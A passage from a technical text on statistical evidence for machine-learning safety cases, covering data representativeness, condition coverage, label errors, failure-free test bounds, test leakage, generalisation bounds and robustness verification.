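Reweighting cannot correct for a situation with no data. If 2% of driving takes place in snow and the test set has no snow images, the weight for snow would be 0.02 divided by zero. The detector might make no errors in snow or fail every time. If its error rate is 6.7% in all other driving, its overall rate could be anywhere from 6.6% to 8.6%. If the target were 0.1%, this gap of two percentage points would be 20 times the target. The team has to collect snow images, keep the vehicle off the road when it snows, or count every input in snow as a failure.

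Weighting can correct only for differences the team has recorded, so the data can still be unrepresentative within a condition. If all 100 night images show well-lit streets, a weight of 6 makes them count for more but does not add any unlit roads.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose thresholds for representativeness, which regulators leave open. They divide each input variable into bins and compare the share of data in each bin, *Q*, with the share expected in use, *P*. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

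*D* = Σ *P* · log(*P*/*Q*)

It is zero when the shares match and grows with their difference. They rate a value below 0.05 as excellent and a value of 0.5 or more as a fail. The test set with 5% night images has a divergence of 0.32 from the operation with 30% night driving, which they would rate as poor.

The method was applied to 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, nearly 90% of the bins contained data, but the divergence was 1.04, a clear failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the expected distribution spread over thousands of feet. The same mismatch scored as good on a second measure, Cramér's V. A standard chi-squared test was also unhelpful, because with so many rows even negligible differences are statistically significant.

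Stefani and colleagues based the expected distribution on engineering assumptions, so the fail rating may reflect a poor assumption as much as poor data. They also checked one variable at a time, so a dataset could have the right share of night images and the right share of rain images but no images of rainy nights. Most importantly, a divergence has no fixed relation to a failure rate. If the pedestrian detector made 1% errors both by day and at night, the mismatch in night driving would not affect its overall error rate.

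### Coverage of conditions

Engineers find missing situations by dividing the operational design domain into conditions and checking which combinations the data contain. The number of combinations grows quickly. AMLAS gives the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of partial occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A check might show that the dataset has no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

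One image of each combination would not be enough to estimate failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent images without an error. For all 16,856 combinations, it would need about five million.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to occur together at least once in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the general version, *t*-way coverage, as the share of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in the dataset. The road sign example has 1,107 pairs, such as "40 mph sign and light rain" or "light rain and early morning". Each image covers six pairs, and 344 well-chosen images can cover them all.

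Pairwise coverage guarantees that the team has tried every pair of conditions at least once, so the test will expose any pair on which the model always fails. If the model fails on 20% of the images with a given pair, a single image has only a 20% chance of exposing the problem. A failure that requires three conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in light rain early in the morning, may go unnoticed because the 344 images include only 2% of the full combinations.

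Engineers can also reduce the number of combinations by removing those that cannot occur or do not matter. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) does this for a system that prevents mid-air collisions. Four of the system's variables, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, give more than six million combinations. Some of these pose no danger, because two aircraft seconds from their closest approach can collide only if their altitudes are already similar. The method reduced the number of combinations to verify by roughly 60%. It then requires at least one data point in every remaining combination, but Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

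Even 100% coverage applies only to the conditions on the list. If the road sign team did not list stickers on signs, it could cover all 16,856 combinations without testing a sign with a sticker. Adding "sticker" and "no sticker" would double the number of combinations and cut coverage to 50%, although neither the data nor the model had changed.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes the conditions engineers design an automated vehicle for from those it actually meets, and leaves measuring the difference to future research. Teams can at least compare their training data with recorded drives, and *Systematic Training and Testing* offers a way to measure the share of combinations of conditions seen in operation that are absent from the training data. If trial drives contain 500 pairs of conditions and 25 of them never occur in training, the result is 5%. But someone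 still has to notice conditions such as stickers in the recordings and add them to the list of conditions being compared.

### Label errors and the smallest error rate a test can verify

A test counts an error when the model's output differs from the label, so wrong labels distort the result. Suppose each of 100,000 test images has a label recording whether a pedestrian is present. A detector is wrong on 0.1% of the images, and 0.5% of the labels are wrong.

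If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the test will show about 599 disagreements between the model and the labels. The model is right and the label is wrong in about 499 of these, and the other 100 are real model errors. The measured error rate is therefore 0.6%, six times the true rate, and it would be 0.5% even for a perfect model.

If a detector disagrees with 0.6% of the test labels and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. Subtracting 0.5% from the measured rate is unsafe because the detector's mistakes and the annotators' mistakes may not be independent. Annotators may overlook the same people in dark clothing that the detector misses, especially if the detector learned from labels by the same annotators. The test counts these shared mistakes as correct answers.

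The team can narrow this range by adjudication, in which experts examine disputed cases and settle the correct answer. Checking the 599 disagreements would identify the 100 real errors among them. To find shared mistakes, the experts also have to check a random sample of images on which the model and the label agree. To show with 95% confidence that shared mistakes affect less than 0.01% of all such images, they would need to check about 30,000 and find no mistakes.

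Before deciding whether adjudication is necessary, the team needs to estimate the label error rate, which it can do by having two people label the same images independently. If each is wrong 0.5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 1% of the images. The team can therefore estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate, but the estimate will be too low if both people tend to make the same mistakes. High agreement can also be misleading when one label is rare. If two people each mark a random 2% of images as containing a pedestrian, they will still agree on about 96% of all images.

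An audit sample is a more direct method. Experts recheck a random selection of labels, and the share they find wrong estimates the overall error rate. Five wrong labels in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The estimate is only as accurate as the experts' judgement. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues on images of the retina, in which three specialists settled labels first by majority vote and then by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels.

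*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows how a label check can become evidence in an assurance case. Software flags labels that are probably wrong, people check and correct them, and the team records how many errors it found. This supports a claim that the team has made reasonable efforts to reduce label errors. The team can't tell from the number of corrected labels how many wrong ones remain, so it also needs to audit a sample of labels after the corrections.

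Many errors can remain in labelled data. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. The images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Excluding very small figures and regions that the original annotators had chosen to ignore, they found 228 pedestrians without labels and 156 badly placed boxes. The number of pedestrians without labels ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size, the required certainty and the treatment of the ignored regions.

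Automated tools missed up to 66% of the label errors. Relabelling by asking 11 people a single question about each box introduced more errors than it removed. The researchers' best labels used an average of 48 responses per box, but still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians in a random sample of 200 images. They too would need adjudication before a team could use them to verify a 0.1% miss rate.

In a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, the same group (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured how better labels change test scores. They relabelled four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In audit samples, the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%. For Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the share missed fell from 11.1% to 3.8%.

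They then tested the same detectors against the old and new labels. Average precision, in percent, changed as follows:

| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

The researchers report that better labels mostly leave the ranking of detectors unchanged. But on KITTI, Grounding DINO, which can search for any object described in words, went from far behind YOLOv8-L to well ahead of it. A team that chose its detector using the old labels might have chosen differently with the new ones.

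Many of the added objects are small or lie in regions that the KITTI annotators had marked "don't care", and YOLOv8-L had learned from labels that left them out. Its fall from 74.7 to 26.7 therefore does not mean that it is three times as dangerous as people thought. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with high confidence, the missing labels amount to only 2.4% of the original total, but that is still too many to verify a 0.1% miss rate. For a safety claim, the team should audit the labels of the objects covered by its definition of a dangerous failure, such as every pedestrian within the vehicle's stopping distance.

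Auditors should also label each image before they see the existing label, because people tend to accept a suggested answer. For kitchen objects in one of the four datasets, showing annotators a suggested class raised the share of votes for it by an average of 16.8 percentage points.

### Synthetic data

A team cannot safely stage a child running in front of a moving vehicle to collect data, so it may have to simulate the scene or alter existing images. AMLAS treats every simulation as a simplification, and calls for developers to identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

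Altering existing images adds less evidence than collecting the same number of new ones. In one AMLAS example, developers rotate chest X-rays in one-degree steps, up to 15 degrees. Doing this in both directions turns 1,000 X-rays into 31,000. The larger set is good evidence about rotation, but its images still come from at most 1,000 patients, so they do not provide 31,000 independent trials for a claim about patients.

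If most of the dangerous scenes in a dataset come from a simulator, a model trained on it may learn to recognise the simulator's image artefacts instead of the danger. Tests in the same simulator would then give misleadingly good results.

A team can measure the gap between simulated and real performance by recreating real encounters in the simulator and comparing the results. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 400 real pedestrians but only 8 of their simulated copies, so the real miss rate is 2.5 times the simulated one. If the detector misses 1% of simulated children in fog, the team might estimate a real rate of 2.5%, but this assumes that the same ratio holds for children in fog, for whom the team has no real data. The team should also check whether the misses occur in the same encounters, because the detector can have different weaknesses in simulation even when the totals are similar.

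The size of the gap varies from task to task. Jung and colleagues' fall prediction model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.577 on synthetic patients. They compare this with a score of 0.56 that other researchers reported for a different model, trained on the same synthetic data and tested on real patients. Because the models differed, this is only a rough indication that the gap was small.

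Tools that search for wrong labels performed well in earlier studies, which tested them mainly on errors that researchers had inserted. Penquitt and colleagues found that three specialised tools detected only 14% to 41% of the real errors in the four relabelled datasets. A simpler method, ranking the object detector's unmatched detections by confidence, found 44% to 62%.

Synthetic data are more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the detector misses a simulated child in fog, engineers can try to reproduce the miss on a test track with a dummy and artificial fog. If it detects 3,000 simulated children in a row, the usual calculation puts its miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only in the simulator.

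## Evidence from training and testing

In the delivery vehicle's small safety case, 3,000 encounters without a miss supported a claim of at most one miss in 1,000. The same calculation works for any component if the testers draw independent trials from its operational profile. When a bound turns out to be false, the usual reason is that the trials didn't meet these conditions, rather than an error in the arithmetic.

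### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each demand. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers make *n* large enough that a component exactly at its limit would rarely get through. For 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time, and a worse component would get through even less often. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − confidence and taking logarithms gives:

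*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*)

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each demand on the software is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown, and a simulator could produce these readings. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The formula gives ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), or 4,603 demands without a failure.

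For Pai's sign detector, the safety analysis set a limit of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation. The formula requires 14,978 taxi operations without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit. An aircraft that approached a sign every ten minutes for eight hours a day would need 312 days to complete them. At 99% confidence, the number of operations rises to 23,024. For any small limit *p*, the number of demands needed without a failure is about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%.

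The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the particular component. If testers used the method on many components, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true failure probability. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a 99% bound of 0.001 as the true value, because the true value could be much higher in the remaining 1% of cases. A probability statement about one component also requires a belief held before the test, which Bayesian updating combines with the test results.

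The test also rejects many good components. A component that misses 0.0001 of signs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none in 15,000 approaches. A 95% chance would require a miss rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

### Tests with failures

If the component fails *k* times in *n* demands, the testers can still calculate an exact bound by solving this equation for *p*:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 1 − confidence, for *i* = 0 to *k*

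The left side is the probability that a component with failure probability *p* would fail *k* times or fewer. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the failure-free rule. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, point out that no tighter bound is possible, because this one uses the exact probabilities. For 15,000 approaches to a sign, it gives:

| Missed signs | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
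|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00020 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.00032 |
| 3 | 0.00020 | 0.00052 |
| 10 | 0.00067 | 0.00113 |

Three misses match the target rate exactly, yet the bound is more than two and a half times the target. The team could plan a longer test that allows one miss in about 23,700 approaches, or two in about 31,500, but it has to choose the plan before seeing any results.

### The cost of Hoeffding's inequality

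Pai uses a different formula for the number of individual images. As the tolerance ε between the measured and the true miss rate, Pai takes 0.012, half the margin between the required 10% and the 12.4% at which the component only just meets its target. The chance δ of exceeding that tolerance may be at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then requires:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 independent images

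An exact calculation needs only about 6,600 images to show, with the same 99.9% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.112 when the measured rate is 0.1. Most of the fourfold difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true rate, so it allows for the variation between samples at a true rate of 50%, where it is greatest. The variation is much smaller near 10%. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, although a true rate below the measured one does no harm, and it uses an upper bound on the tail probability instead of the exact value.

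The difference is much larger for rare failures, because the number of trials grows with 1/ε² in Hoeffding's formula but only with 1/*p* in the failure-free rule. Showing that a failure probability is below 0.0002 after a test without failures takes about 37 million trials with even the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 15,000 with the exact rule. Pai acknowledges that 26,393 is pessimistic and suggests that other methods could reduce it.

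### Reused and leaked test data

A bound holds only if the team chose the model without looking at the test data. Suppose the team trains 20 versions of its pedestrian detector, each with a true error rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 2,000 images. If the versions make their errors on different images, the version with the fewest errors will typically make about 28, or 1.4%. The exact 95% bound from 28 errors is 1.9%, which is below the true rate. Bazinet and colleagues explain that using a dataset to choose a model makes the model's error rate on that dataset a biased estimate.

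The fault shows when the team runs the winner on fresh images and the error rate goes back up to about 2%. If the team lists its 20 candidates before the test, it can correct for the choice by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. For the sign detector, this doubles the number of approaches it must complete without a failure to about 30,000. The correction no longer works once developers study the misses and train new versions to avoid them, because the test data then influence the models. The team then needs a new test set.

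Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the training process. Suppose the team shuffles all the images from its recorded drives and sets aside a random tenth for testing. For almost every test image, the training set then contains an image of the same pedestrian taken a tenth of a second earlier. If the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians it saw in training and 5% of new ones, the measured miss rate will be close to 0.5%. Adding more images of the same kind makes the team more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

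The team can look for leakage by searching the training set for near-duplicates of test images and comparing the error rates with and without them. It can also divide the data by drive instead of by image, retrain the model and see whether the error rate rises. Searching for near-duplicates is harder for general-purpose models, whose training data may include much of the public internet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests such models on 544 new questions and publishes only 112 of them.

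### Neighbouring video frames

Failures tend to occur together on successive images of the same sign. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) describes the same problem in control software. Its inputs change gradually, so a failure on one run suggests that the inputs have entered a region where the next run will fail too.

Suppose the model finds the sign in all of 15,000 images, 12 from each of 1,250 approaches. Treating the images as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0002 on the miss rate. If the model tends to miss the sign in every image of an approach or in none, the test contains only 1,250 independent trials, and the correct bound is 0.0024.

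When the test includes some misses, the team can check for clustering by comparing the overall miss rate with the rate immediately after a miss. If these are 2% and 60%, successive images are clearly not independent. If the test has no misses, the team can't make this comparison and has to justify independence from how it collected the data.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend defining a test run as a period of operation long enough for successive runs to be independent in real use. For the sign detector, a run would be at least a whole approach. Separate approaches can still be related if they all take place at one airport in one dry month. They warn that a few long test sequences may, by chance, all come from the same kind of mission. The team should therefore spread its approaches over many airports and seasons.

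Resampling can also account for clustering. A computer repeatedly draws whole drives at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Kelly and colleagues do this with groups of related questions. The method doesn't work when the test contains no failures, because every new draw also has none and the interval has zero width. When a model's score is perfect, Kelly and colleagues use another formula.

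### Failing, fixing and testing again

If the reactor software fails on its 1,000th demand, the engineers have to fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright show that it is not always cautious to then ignore the 999 successes and repeat the same test of 4,603 demands, because this also ignores the early failure, which is evidence of a poor system. Even a system that nobody repairs will eventually pass if its developers can repeat the test often enough. A sign detector exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing each test of 15,000 approaches, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

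Littlewood and Wright propose counting all demands and failures since the start of testing. To support a claim that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence, the total must reach 4,602 demands with no failure, 6,635 with one, or 8,402 with two. Each total is one lower than its classical equivalent because the calculation is Bayesian and starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. If the software first failed on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version would have to complete another 5,635 without failing.

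They prefer a requirement about future performance, such as the chance that the system will get through its next 1,000 demands without failing. Under the same starting assumption, that chance is 82% after 4,602 successes. If one failure occurs, the total number of demands needed to reach 82% rises to 9,681. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test has to be longer than the first.

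The totals for 99% confidence give less than 99% confidence when read as ordinary confidence bounds, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 passes the first test 1% of the time. If a single failure leads to an extension, it passes either the first test or the extended one about 1.6% of the time.

The rules also assume that repairs do not make the system worse. Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could greatly increase the failure probability. That risk is serious when the repair is retraining a model.

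It is safer to test each retrained version on fresh data and divide the permitted 5% among the attempts. The first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The sign detector would then need about 18,400 approaches without a miss on the first attempt and 21,900 on the second. However the model is retrained, the chance that any unacceptable version passes stays below 5%. An assessor can verify this only from a complete log of attempts, including versions the team abandoned.

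### What training can prove

EASA would like more than a good test score. One aim of its MLEAP project was to obtain "quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation.

Low error on the training data does not guarantee low error on new data. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They added a penalty that pushed apart the network's internal representations of images with the same label. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, while accuracy on new images fell towards 10%, which is no better than guessing.

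A generalisation bound adds a penalty to the training error to allow for this kind of memorisation. The classical approach, uniform convergence, requires the bound to hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are *M* possible models and *n* independent training examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*))

Pai suggests using Hoeffding's formula to choose the size of the training set as well as the test set. The version that gives a size of 26,393 leaves out ln *M*, so it is valid for a test set but not for the data used to produce the model.

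That missing term is huge for a neural network. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights. If each uses 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 374 million possible networks. With 50,000 training images, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below about 5,100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Replacing the number of models with the size of the weights does not necessarily help. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a bound of this type for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% and got 3.8 × 10²¹%.

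PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") use a different penalty. Before training on the data used for the bound, the team chooses a probability distribution *P* over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, *Q*. The penalty depends on how far training has moved the distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*))

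Bazinet and colleagues kept the divergence small by first training a network on a fifth of the data and building the starting distribution around it. For handwritten digits, they obtained an error bound of 2.28% for a network with a test error of 0.82%. This network draws its weights at random, which would be unusual in a braking system. To cover an ordinary network, they measured how often it disagreed with the random one on unlabelled images and added an upper bound on that disagreement to the error bound. This gave a bound of 4.83% for a network with a test error of 0.50%.

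*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) avoids a penalty that grows with the number of weights. For a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.82%, it reports a bound of 8.78%, compared with 946.8% for the older weight-based bound.

Göring and colleagues bound a network's error rate without measuring the complexity of its weights. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network without one of them. They classify each held-out image by finding the training images that this network represents most similarly. The bound adds the error rate of this simple classifier, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with one trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the observed rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling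 error raise the total to 12.4%.

| Bound | Task | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Handwritten digits | 0.50% | 4.83% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, second network trained on a random subset | Handwritten digits | 0.50% | 1.79% |
| Göring and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | Photographs, 10 classes | 4.3% | 12.4% |
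| Göring and colleagues | Photographs, 100 classes | 19.4% | 44.6% |

None of these bounds is close to the sign detector's target of 0.02%. Better mathematics could not close the gap for these networks, because even the best one has a test error 25 times the target. Some of the bounds are low enough to meet a lenient limit on single images, such as Pai's 12.4%, but they assume that the images are independent.

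An ordinary test also gives a tighter bound. If the ResNet-50 gets 4.3% of 10,000 test images wrong, the exact 95% bound on its error rate is below 4.7%, compared with 12.4% from Göring and colleagues' method. The lowest bound in the table, 1.79%, reflects the same advantage, because Bazinet and colleagues trained the second network on a random subset of the data and used the rest as a test set.

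Göring and colleagues report that their method also works when the data change from the ImageNet photographs to a newer collection, ImageNet-V2. However, they calculated the new bound from labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so the result does not show that a bound from one environment holds in another. They caution that their guarantee covers classification error under stated assumptions and does not certify that a system is safe to deploy.

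### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to measure how thorough a test is instead of how often the model fails. Ordinary code coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network, so Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons, or small calculating units, whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their experiments, ten random inputs executed all of the code but achieved less than 34% neuron coverage.

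Pei and colleagues used the measure to guide a search for new test inputs, which found thousands of wrong outputs. The search also looked for inputs on which several networks disagreed, so the experiment does not show that coverage was responsible for the finds. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs it contained. It attributes the earlier successes mainly to the search for adversarial inputs.

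In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage helps test sets expose more defects. They generated test sets with increasingly high coverage and found that these exposed fewer defects. The inputs also looked less natural, and the network's predictions were concentrated in fewer classes.

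A more basic problem for a safety claim is that neuron coverage does not depend on the operational profile. A set of daytime images might activate every neuron in the pedestrian detector without including an unlit road. If coverage is low, the team can look for missing situations, but high coverage does not lower the confidence bound on the failure probability.

### Single tries and consistency

Unlike a fixed pedestrian detector, general-purpose language models usually generate answers partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Asking each question only once does not show how much of the error rate comes from this variation.

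Kelly and colleagues measured it with questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four similar ones, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly. From the six tries, the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. For the same five models, these estimates averaged only 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

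The size of the drop depends on whether errors recur on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all 16 tries correctly 70% of the time, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Most of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so giving it four tries and counting the best one raised its score by only 0.1 percentage points. Across all 18 models, consistent failures and varying answers each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

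The right measure depends on the task. If a system uses one answer per demand, the single-try error rate on inputs from its operational profile gives the failure probability. If a job requires 20 correct answers in a row and errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time will complete the job 67% of the time. A majority vote over repeated answers can remove some errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that recur.

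A second model may not catch those errors either. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed, although they came from three companies. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the scores are not failure probabilities for ordinary use. People answering without tools got 90.8% of a sample of the final questions right, a lower score than the best models. The number of questions is also small for a safety claim. Even if a model answered every question correctly and the 136 independent families were a random sample from its operational profile, the 95% upper bound on the share of families in which it makes an error would still be about 2%.

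## Evidence from robustness checks weighted by expected use

An ordinary test covers only the inputs the team tried. The pedestrian detector may find a person in one test image and miss the same person in a slightly darker copy. A robustness check examines how a model responds within a small region around a tested input. The region usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a set amount, called the radius. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows each pixel to independently become up to 0.1 brighter or darker.

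Some checks test whether the region contains any input that the model gets wrong, called an adversarial example. Others estimate what share of the region the model gets wrong. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers the share more practical because it quantifies how likely random disturbances are to cause a failure.

### Proof, search and sampling

Formal verification tools try to prove that a network classifies every input in a region correctly. Most calculate, layer by layer, a range that includes every value the network could produce for those inputs. If the correct class always scores highest within these ranges, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation, which takes more time.

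*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182, leaving about 6% unsettled.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 of its cases, but some of them allowed only one pixel to change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes. The type of network matters as well as its size. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, the winner proved only 123 of 200 cases, although no pixel could change by more than 1/255. On a cut-down object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels, it proved 66 of 72. On three traffic sign classifiers, no tool proved any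 case, and the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of another 6.6%. With the limit on changes set at 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and only 35.5% with such a proof.

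Assessors also need evidence that the tool itself is correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result, and the winner was among them, with one. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

Language models have too many possible inputs to check every one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explains that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a tool without access to the model's internals may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs that are ten pieces long.

 

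Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs whose structure a tool can describe compactly, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026).

Searching for counterexamples takes less computation. The usual method changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error, and it works on any network for which engineers can calculate that direction. A thorough search might take 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Finding a counterexample proves that the region contains a wrong answer, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the region has none. The competition included 60 cases, some with counterexamples designed to escape the standard search. The winner found 45 of these counterexamples, while a simple tool that relied on the standard search found none.

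Testers estimate the share of wrong answers by running the model on random inputs from the region and counting the errors. For a share of one in a million, this takes millions of runs. Multilevel splitting takes fewer because it works in stages. Each stage keeps the tenth of the samples on which the model comes closest to an error and draws new samples around them. Six stages reach one in a million, so 1,000 samples per stage would take about 6,000 runs.

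In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues used this method on a photograph classifier with 15 million weights, which took about seven seconds per region. They also applied all three approaches to single images. Some of their models had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to cause errors.

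| Model and radius | Formal tool | Smallest change found that causes an error | Estimated share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.3 | No proof | 0.315 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.3 | No proof | 0.791 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Photographs, ordinary training, 0.1 | No proof | 0.019 | 0.42 |
| Photographs, adversarial training, 0.1 | No proof | 0.215 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

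The third model is the only one for which the search settled whether the region contains any errors. It found one well inside the region. For the other three models, sampling suggests errors are extremely rare but cannot rule them out.

### Why averaging does not give a failure probability

Averaging the results of such a check over every image in a dataset does not give a rate of failures per demand. If the results are yes or no, a region with one wrong answer in 10¹⁹ counts the same as one where 42% of the answers are wrong. If they are distances, the average is also a distance, such as the 0.198 average for the smallest change that caused an error in the ordinary digit classifier.

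Averaging shares avoids both problems, but it still gives every image the same weight, however often its conditions occur in use. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier can be robust without being correct, since one that labels everything "dog" is perfectly robust. The check therefore has to compare the model's predictions with the true label, not with its prediction for the original image.

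### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed combining robustness results with the operational profile. Dong and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, extended the method to images. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up their contributions:

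*p* = Σ *u*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *e*ᵢ is the share of wrong answers in that cell.

Their main example is a challenge set by the railway company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a model has to classify it as red or green, like a traffic light. The assessor has to bound the probability that the model gets the next point wrong.

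Dong and colleagues chose the cell size by measuring the smallest distance between points with different labels, which was 0.004013. They set the sides of the cells to 0.004, slightly less than this distance, so that each cell should have only one true label. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

They then used kernel density estimation to estimate how often each cell would occur in use. This method replaces each recorded point with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where points are common. The total at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the estimate *u*ᵢ. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain this estimate is.

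To estimate each cell's error rate, they ran the model on random points in the cell and compared its answers with the cell's label. If the recorded data in a cell all had the same label, they used that label. If the labels conflicted, they set the cell's error rate to 100%. If the cell had no data, they used the model's most common answer there as the true label.

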